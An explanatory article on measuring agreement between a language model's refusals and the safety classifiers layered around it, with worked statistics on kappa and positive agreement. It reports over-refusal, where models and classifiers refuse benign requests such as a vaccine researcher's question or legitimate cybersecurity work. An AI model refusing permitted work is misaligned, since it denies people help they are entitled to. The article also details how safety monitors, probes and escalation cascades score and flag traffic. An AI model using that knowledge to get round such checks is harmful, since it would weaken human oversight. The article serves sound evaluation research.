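# Measuring agreement between a model's refusals and the safety classifiers around it

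## The layers that judge a request in a deployed system

A company that offers a large language model to the public rarely relies on the model alone to turn down dangerous requests. It trains the model to refuse some of them and adds classifiers, usually smaller AI systems that score how likely a request or an answer is to fall under a written rule. Staff or slower automated tools may review conversations later. Each of these components is a safety judge, meaning that it judges whether a request or an answer is acceptable. A safety judge that works alongside others in a deployed system is a layer of that system.

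The layers do not always agree. The model may answer a question that a classifier blocks, or refuse one that every classifier allows. Counting such cases can help a developer find a badly drafted rule or a badly tuned classifier, but the count means little unless the developer knows what each refusal or flag represents. In a refusal, the model itself declines to do all or part of what the user asked. A flag is a classifier's verdict that a request or exchange falls under its policy, the written rules for what that layer should refuse or flag. Depending on the layer, a flag may stop an answer, send the request to another model or only start another check.

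### One biology question, layer by layer

Suppose a researcher at a vaccine company asks why a weakened respiratory virus is growing poorly in her cell cultures. Her purpose is ordinary, since makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. But the same advice would help someone who wanted the virus for an attack. Developers call such knowledge dual-use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the example of live vaccine production to explain why beneficial and harmful biology are hard to tell apart.

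*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers that Anthropic built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's documents on two later, more capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, explain what happens to the user's conversation after a flag. The Fable classifiers may differ in detail from those on Sonnet 4.5, but the layers are of the same kinds.

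The model takes the whole conversation as input. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, training aims to align the model's behaviour with a document called Claude's constitution. Its verdict is text, which may be a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. When Anthropic tested the model without the extra safeguards, it rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics, so the vaccine researcher would probably get her answer if no other layer blocked it.

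While the model writes, a linear probe reads its activations, the numbers that the model computes internally on the way to each token (a word or a piece of one). The probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, W the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The logit is the sum before σ is applied. A running average over recent tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe. Since the model already computes its activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

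In the experiments behind the production system, the probe learned from the scores of a larger classifier, not directly from written rules. The larger classifier had learned from synthetic examples based on written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (Anthropic also calls these rules a constitution, but they are a separate document from the model's constitution.) The probe can therefore inherit the larger classifier's mistakes. It also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A probe flag would not by itself block the vaccine researcher's request, because it only sends the exchange to an external classifier.

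Anthropic's first generation of these safeguards had one classifier for the request and another that read only the answer. An answer can look harmless on its own but harmful alongside the question, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It first assesses the request by itself, then reads the answer in batches as the model produces it, each together with the conversation so far. The same classifier can therefore pass a researcher's question and then flag a long, specific protocol halfway through the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on the Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and web search results, so text that the researcher never typed can also cause a flag.

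For Sonnet 4.5, the external classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, with extra training for the task. The system combines the classifier's logit with the probe's in a weighted score and uses that score to decide whether to flag the exchange. Anthropic tested this in a shadow deployment, recording verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system finally flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges. A probe flag is a request for further checking, and treating it as a judgment of harm would contradict the system's final verdict in about 109 cases out of 110. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a general audience, compares escalation to passing a request up to a manager.

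The same summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Some of the 50 queries may have been harmful, so 0.05% is best taken as the maximum share of that month's traffic that was wrongly flagged.

On the Fable models, the final flag leads to a fallback, in which the system sends the request to another, usually less capable, model instead of blocking it. The biology policy for these models covers weapons and a large fraction of dual-use work, including virology, so the vaccine question would probably trigger it. If it does, the system re-runs the request on Claude Opus 5, tells the user that the model has changed, and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic notes that Opus has its own safeguards and may still block the request.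 The researcher would most likely get an answer from Opus 5, even though Fable itself never refused her.

Offline review happens after a conversation has ended, so a classifier used there has more time and computing power and can be more accurate than one that has to keep pace with the answer. However, Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that it had given this kind of monitoring less weight because the results were not actionable enough. Anthropic also still uses human investigators. In a report on threats disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities its team stopped, and says it used the findings to strengthen its safeguards and informed the authorities where appropriate. Review can also overturn an earlier verdict. When Anthropic ran an experimental nuclear weapons classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, some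 of the conversations it flagged turned out to be benign.

### The same question at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a comparable stack with different intermediate verdicts. OpenAI trains the model to refuse help with the steps towards a biological weapon and with dual-use research on dangerous agents. Outside the model, a fast topical classifier scans every conversation for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It would certainly flag the vaccine question, but the flag would indicate only the topic, not whether the content was harmful. The classifier then passes the content to a safety reasoner, a model trained to assign each response to a threat category and block those that count as high risk.

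For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which, like Anthropic's probe, work on the model's internal activations. When one fires, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then resumes or blocks the answer. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. This can lead to a stricter configuration, an invitation to apply for a trusted access programme, or a ban.

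OpenAI also deliberately makes the monitor outside the model stricter than the model. It says the monitor restricts some biology that the model is not trained to refuse, including help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, which is almost exactly what the vaccine researcher wants. GPT-6 Astra may answer her and the monitor may still block the answer. The policy that either layer applies can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI loosens the monitor's additional restrictions for organisations it has vetted. *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement OpenAI published two days before the launch, says that accounts assessed as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests.

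### How layers combine

In the simplest arrangement, the user gets an answer only if the model does not refuse and no classifier flags the request. Each layer can therefore add false alarms. If the model wrongly refuses 1% of benign requests and a classifier wrongly flags 1%, the system blocks between 1% of them (when both layers err on the same requests) and 2% (when they never do). Harmful requests are also less likely to get through, because every layer has to miss them.

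In a cascade, a layer that needs little computation screens everything, and a more accurate layer examines only what the first one flags. The second layer can correct a false alarm but not a miss, because a missed exchange never reaches it. Designers therefore accept more false alarms from the first layer. In a version without the probe, Cunningham and colleagues tuned the screening classifier to catch the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (attempts by testers to break the safeguards), and it sent about 10% of traffic to the next stage. The version with the probe ultimately flagged 0.050% of production traffic, against 0.036% without it, and used roughly an eighth of the computation.

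A weighted score merges the layers before there is any verdict. The formula for Sonnet 4.5 is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

where each z is a logit. Take an invented exchange on which the probe's logit is 1, a probability of 73%, and the classifier's is −3, or 5%. The final logit is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, which corresponds to 31%. If the system flags above 50%, this exchange passes. The two components were far apart, yet the system produced one verdict, and only someone who had stored both scores could find the disagreement. Combining them pays because the probe and the external classifier make partly different mistakes.

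Anthropic's system uses all three arrangements. The probe and the external classifier form a cascade, the cascade ends with a weighted score, and the model can still refuse anything the classifiers allow.

### Errors and the joint table

A classifier flags a request when the request's score is above a set threshold. A true positive is a flagged request that the classifier's policy covers, and a false positive is a flagged request that the policy does not cover. Lowering the threshold produces more of both. A false negative is a request that the policy covers but the classifier does not flag, and a true negative is one that is neither covered nor flagged.

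SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. The test counted blocks and the model's own soft refusals together, so the true positive rate of 82.9% and false positive rate of 4.7% are for the whole stack.

How well such rates work in practice depends on prevalence, here the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose one biology request in a thousand is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, the system would stop about 83 of the 100 harmful ones and roughly 4,700 of the 99,900 benign ones, so fewer than 2% of its refusals would be correct. Everyday questions are probably easier to clear than test questions, so the real proportion of correct refusals should be higher. Still, developers work hard to lower false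 positive rates that already look small, because even a small rate produces many wrong refusals when most requests are benign.

All of these terms describe how a verdict compares with a policy, and a policy can cover harmless requests. If Fable's rules include dual-use virology, a flag on the vaccine question is a true positive even if the researcher is innocent. Anthropic's use of "false positive" is not entirely consistent. The Fable classifiers have a safety margin, made up of requests that Anthropic blocks out of caution although they are very likely benign. In August 2026, Anthropic counted flags inside the margin as false positives. In the September system card, the term applies only to uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which seems to exclude the margin. Two teams using these different definitions could report different error rates for the same flags.

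Comparing two layers with each other requires no decision about who is right. It requires a joint table, the counts of requests sorted by both verdicts at once. The table has four cells: both layers flag, only one of them flags, only the other does, or neither does. Here are the Sonnet 4.5 figures, scaled to 100,000 queries:

| | Final score flags | Final score does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags | 50 | 5,450 |
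| Probe does not flag | 0 | 94,500 |

The upper right and lower left cells show disagreements. The lower left cell is zero because the cascade never ran the external classifier on those 94,500 queries, and nobody knows how many it would have flagged.

### Four explanations for a disagreement

When a disagreement cell contains many requests, people usually suspect one of three causes. The policy may be flawed, for instance because a rule against growing dangerous viruses makes no exception for vaccine strains, and each layer has learned to fill the gap in its own way. A classifier may be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match how often it is right. If it reports 90% for requests of which only half fall under the policy, it will flag too many of them. Or the request may be ambiguous. Two biosecurity experts using the same rules could disagree about the vaccine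 question because they can't tell from it who is asking or why.

The fourth explanation is that the developer gave the layers different jobs. OpenAI's monitor restricts some biology content that the model isn't trained to refuse. OpenAI also keeps the model's biology safety training separate from the training of its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards, so that they don't all fail on the same requests. Anthropic goes further and releases the same model weights as two products. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic, relaxes some of the safeguards for vetted users, including life scientists. A vetted vaccine researcher may therefore get an answer from Mythos 5.1 that Fable 5.1 would have left to Opus 5, with both products working as Anthropic intended.

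## Turning refusals and classifier flags into comparable verdicts

A joint table of refusals and flags is harder to fill in than the one above for Sonnet 4.5, where both verdicts were scores for the same exchange, because a refusal is an action by the model and a flag is a judgement about a text. The two can differ even when both come from the same model. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), which studies political censorship in language models, had three models label items by whether they encouraged collective action. The models refused 127 of the 618 items (20.6%) that they had labelled as not encouraging it. This figure is provisional, because the labels come from Chinese-language runs and the refusals from English ones, and a model may have had some other reason to refuse.

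A classifier can also flag a harmful request that the model answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looks at harmful requests that models still answered after a change meant to make them refuse more. A classifier had labelled 67.8% of these requests as harmful for a Qwen model and 50.3% for a Llama model, but only 6.3% for Gemma.

The two verdicts may also concern different texts. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) defines two functions. The first, r(S, I, O), equals 1 if the output O is a refusal, given the developer's system prompt S and the messages so far, I. The second, r̂(S, I), predicts whether the model ought to refuse, without seeing any output. A request classifier does roughly what r̂ does. An output classifier reads O, but it checks for material that the policy prohibits, which a refusal normally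 doesn't contain.

### A coding table

The table below shows how to read each combination. "Harmful" means "covered by the policy", and the table assumes the layers apply the same policy. An over-refusal is a refusal of a benign request.

| Request | Model | Request classifier flags | Request classifier passes | Output classifier flags | Output classifier passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | Agreement, both right | Conflict: classifier missed it | Probably a classifier error | Agreement: nothing harmful got out |
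| Harmful | Answers | Conflict: model missed it | Agreement, both wrong | Conflict: harmful answer or false alarm | Agreement, both wrong if the answer is harmful |
| Benign | Refuses | Agreement, both wrong | Conflict: over-refusal | Probably a classifier error | No conflict, but no support for the refusal |
| Benign | Answers | Conflict: false alarm | Agreement, both right | Conflict: false alarm | Agreement, both right |

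Naive counts go wrong in the last column. Suppose a model receives 1,000 requests, refuses the 100 harmful ones and answers the rest. An output classifier flags four of the answers and passes everything else, including the refusals. Only the four flagged answers are conflicts, because the classifier was right to pass the refusals. Someone who codes "refused" and "flagged" as the same verdict will instead count 104 conflicts and conclude that the layers never object to the same request.

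A refusal should be compared with the classifier's verdict on the request, and an output flag with the content of the answer. An exchange classifier like the one on Sonnet 4.5 can supply both the request verdict and the output flag, provided the log shows how much text it had processed when it fired. A flag raised before the answer begins concerns the request, while one raised halfway through probably concerns what the model had written.

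Some guard models (classifiers that screen requests and answers) judge refusal and harmfulness separately. GuardReasoner-8B, used in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), has separate fields for whether the response is a refusal and whether it is harmful. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) instead uses a version of Llama Guard, a harm classifier, to detect refusals. On responses to 50 harmful instructions, it correctly classified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the other responses. This works only because every instruction was harmful, so an answer would normally be unsafe and a refusal safe. Llama Guard could not distinguish answers from refusals on benign requests, because it should label both as safe.

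### Partial answers, redirections and questions

Suppose the model gives the vaccine researcher general reasons why weakened viruses grow slowly, but leaves out the culture conditions she needs without saying so. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, call this partial compliance and count it as a kind of refusal, alongside direct refusal, explained refusal and redirection. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) also counts an on-topic reply to a harmful request as a refusal if it lacks the actionable details. The reply would not be a refusal in *Low-Resource Safety Failures*, whose judge treats a partial answer as a non-refusal. It would not be one in *Which Words a Model Fears* either, which counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What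 the Model Already Refuses* (2026) classes replies that engage with a harmful request but stay non-actionable separately, as "deflected".

These rules also differ on a reply that says "I can't help with that" and then helps. *Which Words a Model Fears* codes it as a refusal, while *Safety Monitors* codes it as compliance.

Whether partial refusals count as refusals can change a study's result. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares a new safety method with ordinary fine-tuning on benign requests that look harmful. The model fully refused 30.1% of them under the new method and 39.9% with fine-tuning. Counting partial refusals as well raises the figures to 39.8% and 40.9%, which removes nearly all of the new method's advantage. Response length doesn't help separate partial refusals from full answers, since their medians were close, at 2,227 and 2,787 characters.

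People find the middle category hard to apply as well. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted replies into compliance, partial refusal and refusal. They agreed on 95.8% of replies overall and 97% of refusals, but only 49% of partial refusals. The overall figure is high because 86% of the replies were plain refusals.

Newer models probably produce more of these difficult replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe output according to its severity and credits indirect help. GPT-5 gave fewer hard refusals than the earlier model o3, and more safe redirections and partial answers without actionable detail.

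For comparison with flags, it is safer to record two facts about each reply: whether the model withheld anything it could have given, and whether the text contains material that the policy covers. The vaccine reply then counts as a partial refusal when compared with the request classifier's verdict, and as text that the output classifier should pass. Where degree matters, a graded scheme keeps more information. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses StrongREJECT, which scores refusal as 0 or 1 and rates convincingness and specificity from 1 to 5 each.

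Replies that redirect the user to safe help can be miscoded when the coding scheme has no category for them. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) gave models 100 unsafe prompts and used a small model to code the replies as refuse, hedge or engage. Anthropic's models often pointed the user to support services, and the coder marked those replies as "engage" although they did not comply. If a request classifier had flagged the same prompts, these cases would count as disagreements even though both the model and the classifier had treated the prompts as unsafe.

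When a model asks a clarifying question, it has not yet complied or refused. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, when asked where to take a friend for dinner, asked what food the friend liked. WildGuard, a safety classifier that also detects refusals, labelled this a refusal, and the human annotators disagreed with one another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* codes such questions as ambiguous when the request is benign but underspecified. In a real conversation, evaluators can often do better by waiting for the user's reply and coding what the model does next.

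Refusals due to inability need a separate code. A weapons classifier should not flag a request to transcribe an audio file, so a model's reply of "I can't process audio" does not count as a disagreement with it. von Recum and colleagues separate "cannot" refusals from "should not" refusals, with 16 categories across the two groups. But the reason for a refusal is much harder to code than the refusal itself. When four people labelled 501 refusals, all four chose the same single category in only about 27% of cases. The sample deliberately favoured unusual cases, so refusals in ordinary traffic should be easier to label, though many models give no reason. A stated reason can also mislead. In one example from Joad and colleagues, a model said it could not give specific pest control advice because it was an AI, and then offered general information.

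### Message, conversation or session

A model that refuses late in a conversation may be responding to everything that came before. Suppose a model answers seven questions about growing viruses and refuses the eighth, while the classifier flags the sixth. Counting by message gives two conflicts, a flagged answer and an unflagged refusal, while counting by conversation gives one agreement. The message count is the better choice if the sixth and seventh answers contained something harmful, because the model's delay in refusing then mattered. On the Fable models, the log must also record which model wrote each reply, since a refusal after a fallback would come from Opus 5.

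An invented example shows the size of the effect. In ten of 100 conversations, each ten messages long, the model refuses once and the classifier flags once, but both verdicts fall on the same message in only four of those ten.

| Unit | Both | Refusal only | Flag only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 4 | 6 | 6 | 984 |
| Conversation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Positive agreement counts only cases where at least one layer refused or flagged. It is 4 out of 16, or 25%, for messages and 100% for conversations.

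A session, meaning everything one user does in a sitting, can link verdicts from separate conversations. Someone whose request the model refuses may open a new conversation and rephrase it, and the classifier may flag only the second version. But longer units also create agreement by chance. Suppose the model refuses 1% of messages and the classifier independently flags 1%. Positive agreement, the share of cases refused or flagged that are both, is then about 0.5% per message. In a session of 100 messages, the chance of at least one refusal is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), as is the chance of at least one flag, and positive agreement rises to 46%. A single message, judged together with its history, is therefore the best default. Longer units suit questions about users or accounts, but a study that uses them should check that both verdicts concern the same subject.

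### How well refusal detectors work

A classifier's flags are already in the log, but refusals have to be inferred from the model's text. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists the usual methods: searching for stock phrases, running a classifier trained to detect refusals, or prompting a general-purpose model to act as judge. It warns that ready-made refusal classifiers may miss the way a particular application declines requests.

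*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods in a study of whether models will design toxins. Two annotators each labeled the same 200 responses, drawn from 32 models. They agreed on 90.5%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement; the next section gives the formula.) They then settled their differences by discussion. A judge trained for the benchmark SORRY-Bench matched their consensus at a kappa of 0.80, about the same as the agreement between the two annotators. A list of 31 phrases such as "I'm sorry" found only 53 of the 94 refusals (56.4%). It missed the others mostly because the models declined in less direct language.

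Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals of legitimate cybersecurity work, checked a set of text patterns against human annotations. The patterns included ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings, and they flagged more refusals than the annotators did, presumably because a model can give a warning and still answer.

Joad and colleagues validated WildGuard on responses to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with benign ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python process. Three people labelled every response. WildGuard matched their label on 96.3% of the 401 responses where all three agreed, and matched the majority label on 89.5% of all 450. These figures imply that it matched the majority label on only about a third of the 49 disputed responses.

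*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) also found that detectors differed from the human majority where annotators disagreed, in a smaller test of 50 responses. Its panel of three detectors differed from the majority on five responses, all of which had split the annotators two to one. Other detectors do very well on clearer material, including the language-model judge in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) and the small guard model in *DDOR* (2026). The guard model missed no refusals in a sample of 400.

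| Detector | Responses | Match with human label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list (Quan and colleagues) | 200 | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| SORRY-Bench judge (Quan and colleagues) | 200 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o as judge (Quan and colleagues) | 200 | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| Text patterns (*Defensive Refusal Bias*) | 200 | 80.0% | 0.60 |
| Phrase matching (Joad and colleagues) | 401 undisputed | 90.0% | 0.80 |
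| WildGuard (Joad and colleagues) | 401 undisputed | 96.3% | 0.93 |
| Model as judge (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*) | 100 | 95.0% | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (*DDOR*) | 400 | 98.5% | 0.97 |

These rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because the samples differ in difficulty and in what the annotators counted as a refusal. A judge may also decline to label a response. In *Safety Monitors*, Claude Opus 5 declined to label some responses, so those were given to an older model, and people labelled the ones that remained. Dropping the responses Claude Opus 5 declined would probably have removed some of the most harmful material.

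### Why judges agree on refusals and diverge on harm

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared two judges on a much larger scale, using over 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. The judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, come from different developers and labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The paper measures over-refusal as the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, and harmful compliance as the share of toxic prompts that lead to unsafe content. For harmful compliance, it merges refusals and safe compliance into one "safe" class, which is also the right coding for an output classifier.

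The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.990 between their rates and a kappa of 0.847. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a hate speech benchmark, their over-refusal estimates were 8.61% and 8.71%. On harmful compliance, the correlation fell to 0.356, and their estimates for the same model differed tenfold, at 0.11% and 1.12%. Al Hasan and Biswas found that disagreement was concentrated in answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning at the start.

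One of the two authors also inspected 50 cases of disagreement and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. If the judges had given different labels in every case and the author had chosen one label per case, these counts would add up to at most 50, not 88. Either the sample included cases where the judges agreed, or the author accepted more than one label for some cases, so the inspection is weak evidence about which judge to trust.

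A judge can usually recognise a refusal from its wording. Harmful compliance is harder to recognise because the judge has to decide how much help is too much and whether a disclaimer makes a difference, and the audit's instructions don't specify either. For example, one XSTest prompt asks for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them. DeepSeek-R1-7B replied with a list that began with emotional support. The audit presents this as unsafe compliance, but another judge could reasonably find the reply too bland to count as unsafe.

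In technical fields, the judge may also lack the knowledge to recognise a harmful answer. Quan and colleagues ran protein sequences produced by models through software that predicts structure and toxicity. The best language-model judge recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that the software marked as plausible toxins. Comparing output flags with harmful answers therefore depends on much less reliable labels than comparing request flags with refusals.

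### How detector errors create disagreement

Even a fairly good detector can make two layers seem to disagree substantially when they agree. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 requests and the request classifier flags exactly the same 100. The table shows what an analyst would see with each of the three detectors Quan and colleagues tested, at the error rates they measured.

| Refusals identified by | Both | Flag only | Refusal only | Neither | Positive agreement |
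|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 11 | 17 | 883 | 76% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 93 | 7 | 111 | 789 | 44% |
| Phrase list | 56 | 44 | 34 | 866 | 42% |

The SORRY-Bench judge finds almost all the refusals but ends up barely ahead of the phrase list. It mistook 12.3% of the answers in the validation sample for refusals, and at that rate it would misread about 111 of the 900 answers here. Because refusals are rare, these errors distort the result in the same way as a classifier's false positives. Everyday answers are probably easier to recognise than replies to toxin-design prompts, so the real distortion would probably be smaller.

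If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them:

true refusal share = (observed share − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of refusals the detector finds, and f is the share of answers it mistakes for refusals. The correction must be applied separately to flagged and unflagged requests. With the SORRY-Bench judge, the observed share of refusals is 92.6% among flagged requests and 12.3% among unflagged ones. The formula turns these into 100% and 0%, which restores the perfect agreement.

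This only works if the detector errs at the same rates on both groups, so it is worth hand-labelling some responses from every cell of the joint table. The 12.3% error rate is also uncertain. It comes from 13 errors among 106 answers, and the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 20%. Quan and colleagues tested how such errors affected their own results by randomly changing labels at the judge's error rates 10,000 times, and their headline measure moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. But their later screening steps removed many of the mislabelled responses, while a joint table keeps every detector error because no screening follows it.

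## Agreement statistics when harmful requests are rare

Once every refusal and flag has a code, the joint table holds four counts, and the analyst has to summarise them. Rare harmful requests make this difficult, because nearly all traffic falls into the cell where neither layer objects, and the common statistics treat that cell very differently. (A layer objects to a request when it refuses or flags it.) Take an invented table of 100,000 requests:

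| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 150 (a) | 250 (b) | 400 |
| Model answers | 150 (c) | 99,450 (d) | 99,600 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Depending on the statistic, agreement between these two layers is 0.43, 0.998 or something in between.

### Seven statistics from one table

Raw agreement, p_o, is the share of requests on which the verdicts match:

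p_o = (a + d) / N = 99,600 / 100,000 = 99.6%

When harmful requests are rare, almost all of the raw agreement comes from d, the number of requests that the model doesn't refuse and the classifier doesn't flag. *Reliability and measurement error* shows how this can mislead with an example of two radiologists who each call five of 200 films abnormal. They never pick the same film, yet they agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%, because both call those films normal.

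Cohen's kappa compares raw agreement with the agreement that two unrelated layers would reach if they objected as often as these do. The model objects to 0.4% of requests and the classifier to 0.3%, so unrelated layers would both object to about 1.2 requests in 100,000 and both allow about 99,301. Their expected agreement, p_e, gives kappa:

p_e = 0.004 × 0.003 + 0.996 × 0.997 = 0.993

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.43

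Chance alone would bring the layers to 99.3%, which leaves 0.7 percentage points to gain, and they gain 43% of that.

Positive agreement leaves out the requests that both layers allow. Negative agreement does the same for the requests to which both object. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the standard formulas:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c) = 300 / 700 = 0.43

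negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c) = 198,900 / 199,300 = 0.998

In one of that article's datasets, examiners reached 94% agreement on the common answer and only 22% on the rare one, a gap that no single figure would show.

The earlier examples about messages and conversations used a simpler share, a / (a + b + c), which here is 150 out of 550, or 27%. The standard formula counts each shared objection twice, once for each layer. From here on, "positive agreement" means the standard version. It is the harmonic mean of the share of classifier-flagged requests that the model refused (50%) and the share of model-refused requests that the classifier flagged (37.5%).

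Kappa and positive agreement almost coincide here (0.427 and 0.429), and the algebra explains why. For a two-by-two table, kappa equals

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When d is much larger than the other cells, only the terms containing d matter in the formula for kappa. The d cancels, so kappa is approximately 2a / (2a + b + c), which is positive agreement. Medical data show the same pattern. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared two kinds of patient record on 32 conditions, some present in fewer than 1% of patients. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.83 and positive agreement from 0.21 to 0.84, while negative agreement never fell below 0.92.

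Kappa cannot reach 1 here, because the model refuses 400 requests and only 300 are flagged. At best, the refusals would include all 300 flagged requests, which would raise raw agreement to 99.9% and kappa to 0.857. The observed kappa is about half of this maximum. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend looking at the maximum as a check on kappa. Dividing kappa by its maximum is more contentious. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) reports that Cohen proposed this correction, but the study found that it seemed to make kappa a worse estimator. Reporting kappa and its maximum side by side is safer.

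The last two statistics keep kappa's structure and change what counts as chance. Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK, in full prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the data look like, so it equals 2p_o − 1, or 0.992. AC1, a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, uses the average objection rate p, here 0.35%:

chance term = 2p(1 − p) = 0.007

AC1 = (0.996 − 0.007) / (1 − 0.007) = 0.996

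| Statistic | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.996 | On what share of requests do the verdicts match? |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.43 | How far does agreement exceed that of unrelated layers with the same objection rates? |
| Positive agreement | 0.43 | When one layer objects, how often does the other object too? |
| Negative agreement | 0.998 | When one layer allows a request, how often does the other allow it too? |
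| Maximum kappa | 0.857 | How high could kappa go at these objection rates? |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.992 | How far does agreement exceed that of two coin flips? |
| AC1 | 0.996 | How far does agreement exceed the lucky guesses, if judges guess only on hard requests? |

### The prevalence paradox

Many researchers distrust kappa because it can be low when raw agreement is high. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this problem in two 1990 papers. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) describes the two paradoxes that Feinstein and Cicchetti found.

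The better known of these is the prevalence paradox. When almost all verdicts fall into one class, expected agreement is close to 100%, so a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa sharply. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derived how kappa depends on prevalence when two judges err independently. Suppose each judge classifies 95% of harmful requests and 95% of benign ones correctly. His formula gives the kappa column below, and the same assumptions give the positive agreement.

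| Harmful share of requests | Raw agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Kappa falls even though the judges are equally skilled in every row. In the bottom row, nearly all flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example of biology requests, and the two judges mostly raise them on different requests. Out of 100,000 requests, each judge flags about 5,090, but only 340 are flagged by both. A developer who wants to know whether one layer's flags predict the other's would be right to conclude from the low kappa that they barely do.

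Kappa is zero whenever only one of two judges varies, because expected and observed agreement are then equal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, got a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one annotator gave the same verdict every time. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The formula can give zero with 13 matches. With 14, it gives 1, or zero divided by zero if every score was identical, so that 0.00 must be a software convention. An analyst should report kappa as undefined when every score is identical.

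The other paradox is that kappa can rise when two layers' objection rates move apart. For example, two layers might agree on 60 of 100 requests. If both object to 45, the first alone to 15 and the second alone to 25, kappa is 0.13. If both object to 25, the first alone to 35 and the second alone to 5, kappa is 0.26, although the first layer now objects twice as often as the second. The effect is tiny when objections are rare. In the large table, kappa is 0.4266 if the 400 disagreements are split evenly and 0.4272 if they all come from the model objecting alone.

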